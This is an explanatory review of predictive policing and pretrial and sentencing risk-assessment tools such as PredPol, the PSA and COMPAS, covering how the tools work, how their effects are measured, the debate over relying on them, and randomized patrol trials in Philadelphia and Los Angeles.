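# Lessons from evaluating algorithmic tools in policing and courts for overseeing high-stakes AI

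## The tools, the decisions they inform and how their effects are measured

Since about 2010, police forces and courts have used statistical predictions to help decide where to send patrols, whom to watch and whom to hold in jail before trial. Most of the evidence comes from the United States. More than 60% of Americans live in places whose courts use some form of risk assessment, according to a 2019 count cited in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025). Police forces, courts and immigration agencies are coercive institutions, meaning public bodies that can legally restrict a person's liberty. If they act on a bad prediction, they may jail a harmless person for weeks or release a dangerous one.

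People often call these tools AI, which makes them sound more elaborate than they are. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of the research on courts, concluded that most of the risk instruments now in use rest on old actuarial statistics, which in practice means a weighted checklist. The review found only one court or parole system that used advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

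### Places, people and cases

Place-based prediction, the best-known form of predictive policing, forecasts where crime is likely so that commanders can direct patrols there. PredPol, once the most widely used commercial product, applied a model of earthquake aftershocks to property crime. It marked boxes roughly 500 feet across on a map, according to a review of the field by the R Street Institute, a US think tank. Risk terrain modeling instead uses features of the street, such as bus stops, liquor stores and vacant buildings, so it can flag a corner before anyone has reported a crime there. Officers may patrol the flagged places, and a city may also try to fix whatever makes them risky. The map gives officers no new power to stop people, but legal scholars worry that officers will treat a computer's flag as the "reasonable suspicion" that US law requires for a stop.

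A heat list ranks people instead of places. Chicago's version, which the police launched in 2012, scored residents from 0 to 500 on their likelihood of becoming a "party to violence", as either shooter or victim. By 2016 more than 280,000 people had scores high enough to draw the department's attention. The city declined to disclose which variables determined the scores. Police received the list but had to decide how to respond to a high score. They could visit the person to give a warning or offer social services. In Pasco County, Florida, where the sheriff's office ran a similar program, deputies repeatedly visited flagged residents and their families, often at night. An evaluation of a heat list therefore partly measures the effects of these visits.

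Judges and parole boards use risk scores, which are numbers or categories that rank a person's chance of a defined event such as rearrest or a missed court date. The inputs are mostly age and criminal history, though some tools add employment or similar facts. Before trial, a judge may release the defendant on a promise to return, attach conditions, demand cash bail or order detention. At sentencing, a low score may support a shorter term or an alternative to prison. Anyone can look up the factors and weights of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), but the company behind COMPAS, a commercial tool central to much of the debate about racial bias, has published little about how the tool works, so outsiders have had to reconstruct it.

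### From nine facts to a recommendation

The PSA is a pretrial tool that a philanthropic foundation, now called Arnold Ventures, paid researchers to build. According to a fact sheet from Stanford Law School (2019), the developers gathered 1.5 million case records from nearly 300 US jurisdictions, discarded about half, tested hundreds of possible factors and kept the nine that best predicted bad outcomes. They left out facts that required an interview with the defendant because these did not improve the predictions. They then estimated how strongly each remaining factor raised the odds of each outcome and rounded the results to give simple points.

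The tool uses those points to make separate predictions of failure to appear in court, any new arrest before trial, and a new arrest for violence. APPR's *How the PSA Works*, the tool's official description, lists which facts count toward each prediction.

| Fact about the defendant | Missed court date | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | | Yes | Only if 20 or younger and the current offense is violent |
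| Current offense is violent | | | Yes |
| Another charge pending at arrest | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | Yes, as any conviction | Yes | Yes, as any conviction |
| Prior felony conviction | Yes, as any conviction | Yes | Yes, as any conviction |
| Prior violent conviction | | Yes | Yes |
| Missed court date in past two years | Yes | Yes | |
| Missed court date longer ago | Yes | | |
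| Prior sentence to incarceration | | Yes | |

Software adds up the points and converts the totals for missed court dates and new arrests into two scores from 1 to 6, where 6 is the highest risk. It converts the violence total into a flag that is either present or absent. APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids courts from merging the three results into one number or calculating them by hand.

Suppose a 21-year-old with no record and no pending charge is arrested for shoplifting. None of the factors in the missed-court score applies to him, so he gets a 1. Only his age counts toward the new-arrest score, which is 2, and he gets no violence flag. A leaflet from Fresno County, California, uses the same two scores as an example and gives success rates of 89% for appearing in court and 85% for avoiding a new arrest.

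An older man with a long record, a pending charge and several missed court dates might score 5 for missed court and 6 for new arrest. In the data behind the PSA, 35% of people with his missed-court score failed to appear, and 55% of people with his new-arrest score, the top band, were arrested again. The other 45% were not, though some may have committed offences the police didn't know about. Violent crime was rarer, with a rate of 11.1% in the highest of its six underlying bands.

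The PSA only makes predictions, so each jurisdiction writes its own decision framework for what to do about, for example, a 55% chance of rearrest. The framework is usually a grid with one score along each side, and each box contains a recommendation, the action the court's policy advises for people with those scores. In Fresno's leaflet, the recommendation for the young man is release on his own recognizance, meaning he promises to return without paying any money upfront, and the recommendation for the older man is release with pretrial services.

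Local officials fill in those boxes. APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* suggests that a committee of judges, prosecutors, defense lawyers, jail staff, police and victim services staff choose the level of release they would typically want for each pair of scores. Their choices depend on how much crime they will tolerate to keep a person out of jail, and on what supervision the county can pay for. According to the guide, someone with no criminal history who is charged with first-degree violence will score very low, but many jurisdictions move such people to a stricter level. That decision may be right, but it isn't based on the PSA's data.

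The same scores therefore lead to different advice in different places. In Davis County, Utah, Utah Courts' *Pretrial Release Conditions Matrix* recommends court reminders, phone check-ins and in-person reporting. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the framework recommended either cash bail or release on a signature. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021), which uses Dane County's data, treats both the scoring and the recommendation rules as design choices that a court could change to improve results.

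A decision that departs from the tool's recommendation is called an override. Adherence is the share of cases in which officials follow the recommendation. Because judges are free to decide otherwise and may know more about the case, APPR dislikes the word "recommendation" and prefers "presumptive" conditions, meaning a starting point. The reason for an override can be unclear. The judge may think the prediction is wrong, or may accept it but disagree with the committee about how much risk to tolerate.

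### Accuracy, decisions and outcomes

People who say one of these tools "works" usually conflate three questions: whether its predictions are accurate, whether they change what officials do, and whether those changes lead to less crime, fewer missed court dates or fewer people in jail.

Accuracy is the easiest to study and has the largest literature. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen person who went on to fail had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. A coin flip gets 0.5 and a perfect tool gets 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six pretrial tools that found values from 0.64 to 0.73, which is useful but far from perfect. When tools count arrests, they measure police activity as well as crime, so their predictions can steer the enforcement that later appears to confirm them. Missed court dates are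 a cleaner measure because they depend much less on where police patrol.

How often decisions match a tool's advice is a poor measure of whether the advice changes them. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) found that the judge's decisions in Dane County matched the recommendation in about 75% of cases when the judge saw it and about 70% when the judge did not. Someone who looked only at the cases with advice might have credited the tool with all of the agreement, but the advice increased it by between five and six percentage points.

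Better outcomes also require the action itself to do some good. A risk score estimates what will happen if the court takes no special action. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Triage Score* that this estimate does not measure how the person would respond to cash bail. Some defendants would offend with or without bail, and some would offend in neither case. Bail prevents a crime by some of the others and makes the outcome worse for the rest. Two people with the same score can belong to different groups. According to the studies APPR summarizes, court date reminders improve appearance rates by roughly 30 to 50%, while research on pretrial monitoring has mostly not found a reduction in arrests. An accurate score used to assign people to monitoring could therefore easily leave the arrest rate unchanged. Liu and colleagues note that even a weak predictor might help by making judges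 more consistent.

### The outcomes nobody sees

Even accuracy is harder to check than it seems, because of the selective labels problem, a term from the 2017 paper *The Selective Labels Problem* by Lakkaraju and colleagues. A court learns whether a defendant would miss a hearing only if a judge releases the defendant. If the defendant stays in jail, nobody observes what they would have done.

Suppose 100 defendants have the same score. A judge releases 70 of them, and 14 of the 70 miss court, a rate of 20%. The other 30 stay in jail. If they resemble the people the judge released, 6 of them would have missed court, and the true rate for the whole group is 20%. But the judge may have noticed something the score does not include, such as a remark about leaving town. If half of the 30 would have missed court, the true rate is 29%. Without some assumption about the 30, we can only conclude that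 the true rate is between 14% and 44%.

Real court data has gaps of this kind. *Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017) uses bail records in which judges released 69% of defendants on recognizance and set bail for the other 31%. Fewer than half of those with bail set were released, so about 17% of all defendants have no outcome on record. The PSA's developers used only records of people who had been free at some point before trial.

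Researchers can guess whether defendants who were denied bail would have returned to court, but the guess affects a model's predictions. For *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, Steging and Zbiegień (2026) trained models on 90,732 Pennsylvania cases. Only 0.01% of the defendants denied bail had a missed court date on record, mostly because of events such as escape or death. Taken at face value, these records would make them appear to be the most reliable defendants in the state. Steging and Zbiegień tried five ways of handling these cases, all based on assumptions that can't be verified. One accepted the records as they stood, another assumed that everyone in detention would have fled, and the rest fell in between or dropped the cases. The choice changed the models' predictions, sometimes by more than switching to a different type of model did.

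*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) uses lending to show why past data can test some tools better than others. If a tool would refuse a loan that a human officer approved, the repayment record shows who was right, but if it would approve a loan that the officer refused, there is no repayment record to check. In court, past data can therefore test a tool that is stricter than the judges but provide little evidence about a more lenient one, which is the kind that reformers who want to reduce jail populations need to evaluate.

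### Four ways to measure an effect

A randomized trial isolates a tool's effect most clearly. Researchers randomly choose which cases, people or places get the tool, so the two groups differ only by chance and by the tool. In Dane County, the judge received the PSA for a random selection of hearings. In the Utah trial that Imai and colleagues describe, each defendant was randomly assigned to one condition for all of their arrests and did not know which one.

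Randomizing the advice also avoids part of the selective labels problem, through arithmetic that Ben-Michael and colleagues worked out. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants and every decision is either release or jail.

- Without the tool, judges release 700 people and 140 of them miss court.
- With the tool, judges release 720 people and again 140 miss court.

Nobody knows how many of the 1,000 people in each group would miss court if judges released them all, but because people were assigned to the groups at random, that number, N, should be about the same in both. In each group, 140 of the people released missed court, so N − 140 of those jailed would have missed it too. Without the tool, judges jailed 300 people, 440 − N of them needlessly. With the tool, they jailed 280, 420 − N of them needlessly. The tool therefore spared 20 people a needless stay in jail, whatever the value of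 N. The trial can measure only this difference, not either group's error rate, but the difference is what a court needs to decide whether to buy the tool.

Often a whole state adopts a tool at once, which makes a trial impossible. Researchers then measure how outcomes changed after the adoption and compare that with the change in a group the tool did not affect. If the rate of missed court dates falls by five percentage points in the state with the tool and by three in a similar state without it, the tool's estimated effect is a reduction of two points. This assumes that the rates in both states would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Liu and colleagues warn that risk tools tend to arrive together with bail reform and new prosecution policies, so researchers cannot tell which of them caused a change in outcomes.

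Score cutoffs offer another way to measure a tool's effect. If the recommendation changes from release to detention at a certain score, people just below and just above that score are nearly identical except for the recommendation. A jump in outcomes at the cutoff is therefore good evidence of an effect. But this evidence applies only to people near the cutoff, and a tool that helps with borderline cases may do nothing for the obvious ones.

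The last design relies on the near-random assignment of cases to judges in many courts. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) uses it to test whether judges who override a tool do better than the tool would have done. The paper starts with defendants below some risk cutoff and looks at how misconduct varies between strict and lenient judges. Suppose a judge who releases 80% of these people sees 10% of them fail, and one who releases 90% sees 11% fail. Extending the line suggests that about 12% would fail if judges released everyone below the cutoff, as the algorithm would. The paper repeats this for many cutoffs, then compares each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that lenient judges don't look unskilled merely for being lenient. The method is weakest where it extends the line, because it is estimating the results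 of releases that no judge made.

*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions* (2025) observes that most trials and judge comparisons also assume that a judge's readiness to follow advice is fixed. If that readiness depends on how a court introduces the tool, a pilot's results may not hold in a full rollout.

### Reading a null result

Many evaluations of these tools end in a null result, meaning no statistically detectable effect. A null result can mean that the tool had no effect or that the study was too small to detect one.

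The Dane County analysis covered 1,891 cases, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put the frequency of its main outcomes at close to 30%. They call the analysis reasonably powered and take its null result to mean that the technology is far from transforming criminal justice. The standard formula for comparing two groups partly supports them. A trial of this size would usually detect a change of about six percentage points, such as a fall from 30% to 24%. It would usually miss a fall from 30% to 27%, which would still be worthwhile in a large court system. For rare outcomes, only larger proportional changes are detectable. If 5% of defendants are arrested for violence, the same trial could reliably detect only a change of around three percentage points, which is more than half of all such arrests.

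The useful figure in a null result is the range of effects that are consistent with the data. A narrow range around zero is real evidence that the tool makes little difference, while a wide range mostly indicates that a larger study is needed.

A null result also does not show why the tool made no measurable difference. Judges may have ignored its advice or already been doing what it recommended. They may have followed advice to order a form of supervision that does not prevent crime. Benefits for one group of defendants may have canceled out harm to another. A court would respond differently to each explanation, by retraining judges, dropping the tool or paying for something better than supervision. It can tell the explanations apart only if the researchers recorded judges' decisions as well as the outcomes.

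## Three views on how far to rely on these tools

Lawyers, researchers and reformers disagree about how much officials should rely on algorithmic predictions. Some want judges to follow the predictions in nearly every case. Others want the predictions to remain advice, and a third group wants courts and police to stop using them. Most of the debate is about bail, where judges decide quickly and the decision depends largely on a forecast.

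### Follow the prediction and limit discretion

In *Presumptive Use of Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, law professor Slobogin (2023) argues that a well-validated tool should "dictate" most bail decisions. Slobogin wants far fewer people in jail. American jails hold hundreds of thousands of people awaiting trial, many on minor charges, but Slobogin thinks the public fears crime too much to accept an end to pretrial detention. As a compromise, Slobogin proposes that courts detain only people with high risk scores. In a study of Cook County, Illinois, the PSA put 7% of arrestees at high risk of missing court and 8% at high risk of violent crime, so courts could release most people.

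Slobogin expects judges, nearly all of whom face election, to drift back toward detention if the law lets them. So he would let them depart from the risk score only on extremely persuasive evidence, such as a threat to kill a spouse, or a new job and car for someone who had neither when he missed court before.

The proposal covers only tools that are fitted to local data and rechecked periodically. Slobogin suggests that detention should require something close to the certainty police need for an arrest, which judges in one survey put at 45% on average. The PSA's top band has a 55% rearrest rate, which meets that standard. But Slobogin also cites a New Mexico study with a false positive rate of 71% even if courts detained only people with a score of 6. If about seven in ten of those detentions would be needless, the highest score does not meet Slobogin's standard.

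### The New York bail simulation

The best-known evidence for relying on predictions comes from bail cases in New York City. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a machine-learning model on past cases and asked what would have happened if it had made the decisions. The model combined many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

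New York suited the comparison for two reasons. State law made the risk of missing court the focus of the bail decision, so judges and the model had roughly the same goal. Cases also reached judges more or less at random, and judges differed widely in how often they released defendants. The most lenient fifth had a release rate nearly 25 percentage points higher than the strictest fifth, according to Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021) in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*.

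Differences in leniency between judges help with the selective labels problem. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80. Because cases are assigned randomly, both groups of judges see similar defendants. The researchers take the 90 people whom the lenient judges released, and whose behavior they can therefore observe, and have the model pick the 10 riskiest to jail, which leaves 80. If 8 of those 80 missed court, compared with 11 of the 80 released by strict judges, the model chose better than the strict judges at the same jailing rate.

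Kleinberg and colleagues also estimated what would happen if the model replaced judges altogether, which meant simulating the release of people whom judges had jailed. They used differences between judges to estimate how those people would have behaved if released, and tried a range of assumptions about defendants whom even the most lenient judges kept in jail.

In simulations, the model could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. "Crime" here mostly means missed court dates, so robberies would not necessarily fall by a quarter. Racial disparities also shrank.

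According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the judges gave too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk people accused of something minor and treating low-risk people as dangerous when the accusation was serious. Stricter judges jailed additional people from across the whole range of risk, rather than just the next-riskiest defendants. Even a model trained to imitate the judges did better than they did, probably because it applied their habits more consistently.

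A later analysis of the same data, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also review, gives more limited support for replacing judges. It estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes about risk. Letting the model make only the decisions where such mistakes occurred improved results, but letting it make every decision could improve or worsen them, depending on how one weighed the harm of jail against the harm of misconduct.

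### From a simulation to a courtroom

In a simulation, the model replaces the judge. In a real court, a tool advises one, and the projected gains will appear only if four things are true:

- The tool predicts better than the official.
- The official acts on the prediction.
- The decision changes what people do.
- The official's only aim is to reduce risk.

The New York study supports the claim about prediction only for a custom-built model, not for the weighted checklists most courts use. Ludwig and Mullainathan, two of its co-authors, later wrote that some tools in use were no more accurate than judges. They blamed poor construction and weak regulation, since no safeguards stop an agency from buying a badly built tool.

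The simulation provides no evidence about whether officials would act on the advice, because nobody in it could refuse. Slobogin would make the advice close to binding to keep officials from ignoring it.

Jail almost automatically changes people's behavior, at least while they are held, because someone in a cell can't skip a hearing or rob a store. Patrols, warning visits and phone check-ins don't guarantee a change.

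A tool can look better than a judge because researchers measured only what it was built to predict, an error Ludwig and Mullainathan call "omitted payoff bias". This is less of a concern for bail in New York, where risk is almost the only aim. Kleinberg and colleagues also checked other goals that judges might have had, and Ludwig and Mullainathan report that the model beat judges on rearrests and violent crime too. The concern is much greater in sentencing, where judges also consider blame, remorse and the defendant's circumstances.

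They also reject the idea that officials should follow an algorithm as often as possible. An algorithm learns from far more cases than any judge will see, but the judge may know more about the case at hand. People disagree about whether to bind judges to the algorithm's score mainly because they disagree about whether judges use that extra knowledge well.

### Keep the tool advisory

The PSA's makers want judges to see the score and remain free to depart from it. Arnold Ventures presents the tool as an improvement on money bail, which does not address whether a defendant will return to court or commit a crime. But *Responsible Use of the PSA*, guidance that Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR) issued with Arnold Ventures around 2021, rules out detention based on a score alone. US law permits pretrial detention only after a hearing with strong protections for the defendant, and only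 when no conditions of release would give reasonable assurance against flight or serious crime, which a score cannot establish.

APPR therefore wants courts to keep detention out of their recommendation grids. It also opposes the common practice of moving everyone with a serious charge to a stricter level, because an automatic increase undermines the research behind the scores and is made without regard to the individual. A judge may still depart from the grid because of something a particular defendant has done. APPR also asks courts not to color any box orange or red. Most people with high scores do fine on release, and a warning color might alarm judges needlessly.

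The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) applied similar reasoning to sentencing. Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. A COMPAS report rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The trial judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record and the risk assessment, and imposed six years in prison and five under supervision. Loomis appealed, objecting that he could not check the formula because it was secret, that the sentence was based on data about other people, and that the score took his gender into account.

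The court upheld the sentence but restricted how judges may use COMPAS. They may consider a score when diverting low-risk offenders from prison, judging whether someone can live safely under supervision, or setting conditions. They may not use it to decide whether or how long to imprison someone, or as the deciding factor on supervision. These rules are hard to reconcile, since diverting someone from prison is a decision about imprisonment. The court also required judges to state other reasons that independently support the sentence. Every report with a COMPAS score must now include written warnings, including that the formula is secret, that some studies raise concerns about racial bias, and that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population.

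These limits exist partly because a score leaves out facts. The Wisconsin Supreme Court noted that the state corrections department expected its own staff to disagree with the score in about 10% of cases. It also noted that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and past failures on supervision could score medium or high for risk of violence without ever having committed a violent offense.

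Another reason is that a sentence has aims besides preventing the next crime, including retribution, deterrence and rehabilitation. Someone who is likely to reoffend may still deserve a short sentence. Virginia's judges, for example, often gave young defendants more lenient sentences than the state's tool advised, even though being young tends to raise a risk score.

The last reason is accountability. A judge who must give reasons can be challenged on them, but *Loomis* shows that those reasons may reveal little about how a score affected the sentence. At a later hearing, the trial judge said the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court concluded that the score had received little or no weight. Nobody can observe the sentence Loomis would have received without the score, and a judge who has seen a high score can usually find other reasons for a severe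 sentence. Chief Justice Roggensack stressed in a separate opinion that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. It is hard to tell from one judge's explanation which of these the judge did. A randomized trial could detect reliance across many decisions, though not in any single one.

The accountability argument may even favor the tool at bail hearings. Slobogin points out that judges almost never explain bail decisions in writing, whereas the PSA's formula is public.

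### Withdraw the tools

In February 2020, the Pretrial Justice Institute, a US reform group that had spent years urging courts to adopt risk scores, withdrew its support. In its *Updated Position on Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools* (2020), the institute objected partly to the tools' data, which reflect racial inequality in policing and courts. It argued that using such data deepens the inequality, whatever the tool's design.

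The institute was also disappointed, because it had expected risk scores and an end to money bonds to shrink jail populations. Some places released many more people, but many did not, and racial disparities persisted in both groups. Where reform succeeded, the institute credited officials' commitment to jailing fewer people. It had always opposed using scores to decide detention, and now it also opposed using them to choose restrictions such as curfews, drug tests and electronic monitoring. It recommended issuing more citations, holding adversarial hearings before detention, and helping people with transportation and treatment so they could return to court.

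The statement gives no figures, and readers cannot use it to separate the effect of a tool from the effect of the reforms around it. In the same month, NAPSA (2020), the association of US pretrial services agencies, recommended the tools, citing two decades of research and experience in Washington, D.C., Kentucky and New Jersey. NAPSA saw the tools as a way to expose bias in local bail decisions.

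The Pretrial Justice Institute's fuller report, *The Case Against Pretrial Risk Assessments*, adds that the tools don't accurately predict how people will behave. That claim goes too far if it means the scores contain no information, because their AUC values are clearly better than chance, but the scores are often wrong about individuals.

*Civil Rights and Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2019) makes a more cautious case. It concedes that there is no evidence that the tools harm public safety, but finds it unclear whether they usually produce large and lasting reductions in jailing. It argues that the risks of using a score are unnecessary because other well-supported measures can reduce jailing without one. This places the burden of proof on the tools' supporters, so a null result counts against adoption.

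COMPAS became the main test case for claims of racial bias. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica analyzed scores from Broward County, Florida, and found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled higher risk. The tool's maker disputed the analysis, and critics replied that such a gap can arise even when a score means the same thing for everyone. Suppose police rearrest 60% of people labeled high risk and 20% of those labeled low risk, whatever their race. If half of one group is labeled high risk, a third of its members who are not rearrested will have had that label. If only a fifth of another group is labeled high risk, the share falls to 11%. When groups have different rearrest rates, no imperfect tool can have both scores that mean the same thing for each group and equal error rates. Cofone and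 Khern-am-nuai (2026) respond in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* that arrest records don't show who commits crimes, so differences in rearrest rates cannot by themselves excuse the gap. Using causal methods on the same data, they found that models like COMPAS made the racial bias in the records worse.

Better data would not remove the objection to restricting people's liberty on the basis of group statistics. A court that jails everyone in the PSA's top band also jails the people in it who would have stayed out of trouble. Some critics call this profiling and want judges to hear defendants' own stories. Slobogin replies that stories can backfire, because a judge may treat a deprived background as a sign of danger or find middle-class defendants easier to understand. He adds that US law treats pretrial detention as regulation rather than punishment, and that the Supreme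 Court allows it on grounds of risk. This legal point answers the constitutional objection better than the moral one, because detainees lose their liberty however the law classifies their detention.

*Bias In, Bias Out* (Mayson, 2018) takes a position between reform and withdrawal. It argues that a risk officials cannot assess without racial distortion "cannot justify state coercion", and that when they can assess a risk reliably, they should respond with support instead of restraint wherever possible. On this view, even a heat list could be useful for offering services. Using one to justify repeated police visits would be harder to defend than using a score at a bail hearing, because a bail defendant has been arrested on probable cause, while a person on a heat list may be suspected of nothing new.

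Lawmakers have adopted parts of these positions, with human oversight duties for some tools and bans on others.

### Compared with what?

Supporters of the tools reply that withdrawing them would leave decisions to officials who are also biased and often wrong. Law360's *Risk Assessment Tools Are Not A Failed 'Minority Report'* points out that judges without a score still look at criminal history, so removing the tool does not remove the tainted data from their decisions.

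The evidence against unaided judges is substantial. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) emphasize in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* that predicting defendants' behavior is extremely hard for anyone. In research that Ludwig and Mullainathan review, judges in Essex County, New Jersey, recorded how likely they thought 960 defendants were to reoffend. Twenty years later, the correlation between those predictions and what happened was only about 0.2. In Louisiana, judges gave sentences about 6% longer after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost.

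Judges' decisions also show racial bias. Another study used the near-random assignment of cases to judges to compare Black and white defendants whom judges had only narrowly decided to release. The Black defendants were rearrested less often, which suggests that judges had held them to a stricter standard. Later work attributed about two-thirds of the gap in release rates between Black and white defendants to discrimination.

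Slobogin cites a San Francisco study of 2,298 arrestees that recorded the PSA-based recommendation alongside what the probation department and the judge each favored.

| Group | PSA favored detention | Probation department favored detention | Judge ordered detention |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 24% | 39% | 58% |
| Black | 17% | 43% | 65% |
| Hispanic | 9% | 27% | 52% |

Officials were harsher than the PSA toward every group, but the gap was larger for Black arrestees (48 percentage points) and Hispanic arrestees (43) than for white arrestees (34). The extra detentions may not have been mistakes, since officials may have known things the score omitted. Still, the figures make it hard to assume that human discretion corrects a tool's racial bias.

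Ludwig and Mullainathan add that algorithms are easier to fix than people. Researchers can run a tool on thousands of old cases, find a pattern of errors and change the formula, but they cannot do this with a judge.

This reply works well against anyone who treats unaided judgment as neutral, but it doesn't settle whether a court should buy a tool. If judges keep the final say, the relevant comparison is between judges with the score and judges without it. A tool that beats judges in a simulation may still leave their decisions unchanged, or give them a respectable reason for detaining people they already wanted to detain. As an alternative to risk scores, the Pretrial Justice Institute proposes more citations, better hearings and more practical help, and the evidence about football losses doesn't show how a score compares with those.

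### The factual questions

Evidence cannot determine how many needless detentions are worth one prevented crime, or whether group statistics can ever justify a cell. It can help with several other questions on which the three views depend:

- Do patrols, warnings and release conditions chosen with the help of predictions reduce crime or missed court dates?
- Do judges decide differently when they see a score, and does any change last once a whole state has adopted the tool?
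- When officials override a recommendation, do they do better than the tool would have done, and what leads them to follow or reject it?
- Do predictions distort the records that later predictions use?
- Does a legal duty of human oversight lead officials to catch errors?

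## Does sending police to predicted places reduce crime?

The main evidence comes from randomized trials run between 2011 and 2016 in Philadelphia, Los Angeles and Shreveport, Louisiana. None was conclusive, partly because crime on any one city block is rare.

A police department that starts using forecasts usually chooses places to patrol by a new method and also has officers spend extra time there. If crime then falls, the extra patrol may be the only cause. Criminologists already had good evidence for hot-spot policing, in which officers concentrate on places where many crimes have happened before. *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) cites a review in which 80% of such programs reported noteworthy reductions in crime and disorder. Forecasting software is therefore worth buying only if it picks better places than a map of past crimes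 does, and if patrolling those places prevents more crime.

Philadelphia tested the combined effect of forecasts and patrols. In Los Angeles and Shreveport, officers in both groups patrolled selected places, but only the treatment group used a forecast to select them.

### Philadelphia

Ratcliffe and colleagues left out the city's airport and its lowest-crime police district, then sorted the other 20 districts into five blocks of four similar ones. Within each block, a random draw gave each district a different way of working:

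- In awareness districts, officers heard at roll call which places the software had flagged and were asked to pay attention to them when free.
- Marked-car districts added a police car, usually with two uniformed officers, that patrolled only the flagged places.
- Unmarked-car districts did the same with an unmarked car, often with officers in plain clothes.
- Control districts had no access to the forecasts and policed as usual.

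A commercial program called HunchLab flagged three boxes per district for each eight-hour shift. Each box was 500 feet across, little more than a city block. The trial covered daytime property crime for three months in summer 2015 and then, after a new random assignment, evening violent crime for three months that winter. Officers could not stay inside a single block, especially on one-way streets, so the researchers also counted crimes in the boxes surrounding each flagged one.

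The cars had no location tracking, so observers rode along on 101 shifts to see how much patrolling took place. In the property-crime phase, there were only about three and a half hours of the shift when at least half of the observed cars were in the target areas.

| What officers did | Property crime compared with control districts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Heard about the places at roll call | 11% more | 57% fewer to 175% more |
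| Patrolled in a marked car | 31% fewer | 73% fewer to 78% more |
| Patrolled in an unmarked car | 13% more | 57% fewer to 184% more |

The trial's headline result is a 31% reduction in property crime, but the uncertainty interval runs from a very large drop to a large increase. Control districts recorded only 68 property crimes in their target areas over the three-month phase, so a 31% cut would have prevented about 21 crimes across five districts, or roughly four per district. Property crime also appeared to be lower in the eight hours after the marked cars left, which is some evidence, though also uncertain, that offenders did not simply wait for the cars to leave.

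The intervals for marked and unmarked cars overlap almost completely, so the results don't show that visible police deter crime and hidden police do not, though that is plausible. Violent crime was 24% higher in marked-car districts than in control districts, 56% higher in awareness districts and 4% higher in unmarked-car districts. Ratcliffe and colleagues could think of no theoretical reason for the increases and warned that the counts were tiny. The 24% increase may be noise, but then the 31% decrease calls for almost as much caution.

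In a follow-up paper, *Was the pope to blame?*, Taylor and Ratcliffe (2020) asked what the trial would have needed to produce a firm result. The title refers to Pope Francis's visit in September 2015, which forced a break between the trial's two phases. They looked only at the flagged boxes, where property crime occurred on 3.3% of shifts in control districts and 1.3% in marked-car districts. Even if patrols reduced crime by that much, the trial had only about a 14% chance of producing a statistically significant result. Doubling its length would barely have helped. Having 23 districts in each group instead of five would have raised the chance to only 32%. Of the single changes they tried, only making the target areas 15 times larger raised it above 80%, the usual standard.

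Crime forecasting is promoted for its precision, but smaller areas and shorter shifts leave fewer crimes for police to prevent, which makes it harder to show that they prevented any. Larger areas would make a trial more informative, but they would also expose more residents to extra police attention.

### Los Angeles and Kent

The strongest claims for forecasting come from a 2015 paper by Mohler, Short and colleagues, *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*. It pitted the earthquake-style algorithm behind PredPol against human crime analysts in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. The algorithm estimates the rate of crime in each box at time t as

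λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the box's long-run crime rate, estimated from the past year. The sum adds a temporary increase for each earlier crime in the box, which occurred at time tᵢ. θ is the average number of further crimes each crime sets off, and ω controls how quickly the increase fades.

Mohler and colleagues first measured accuracy on days when officers did not act on the forecasts. The algorithm and an analyst each placed 20 boxes, 150 meters across, for every 12-hour shift. The table shows the share of crimes that fell inside their boxes, and the same share for a simple map that ranks boxes by the number of crimes in the past seven days.

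| Police area | Algorithm | Analyst | Seven-day map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% | 6.2% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% | 3.5% |

The algorithm predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as many crimes as the analysts did. It also saved labor, since the analysts spent 1.5 to 4 hours a day placing boxes.

Some of this advantage may come from using a longer period of crime data. The Los Angeles analysts focused on recent crimes, and in Southwest only 27% of their boxes reappeared the next day. The algorithm used a year of data and repeated 97% of its boxes the next day, and 62% were still in place after 30 days. It mostly found places with persistent crime, which an ordinary map of the past year's crimes would also show. Mohler and colleagues cite tests on historical data in which similar models beat long-term maps, but they did not include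 such a map in their own comparison.

The Kent trial tested only how accurate the predictions were. In three Los Angeles police divisions, officers also patrolled the predicted boxes. Each day a random draw decided whether they received the algorithm's map or the analyst's. The maps looked alike, and officers did not know there were two kinds. The trial covered 510 days, and officers spent an average of about half an hour a day in each box.

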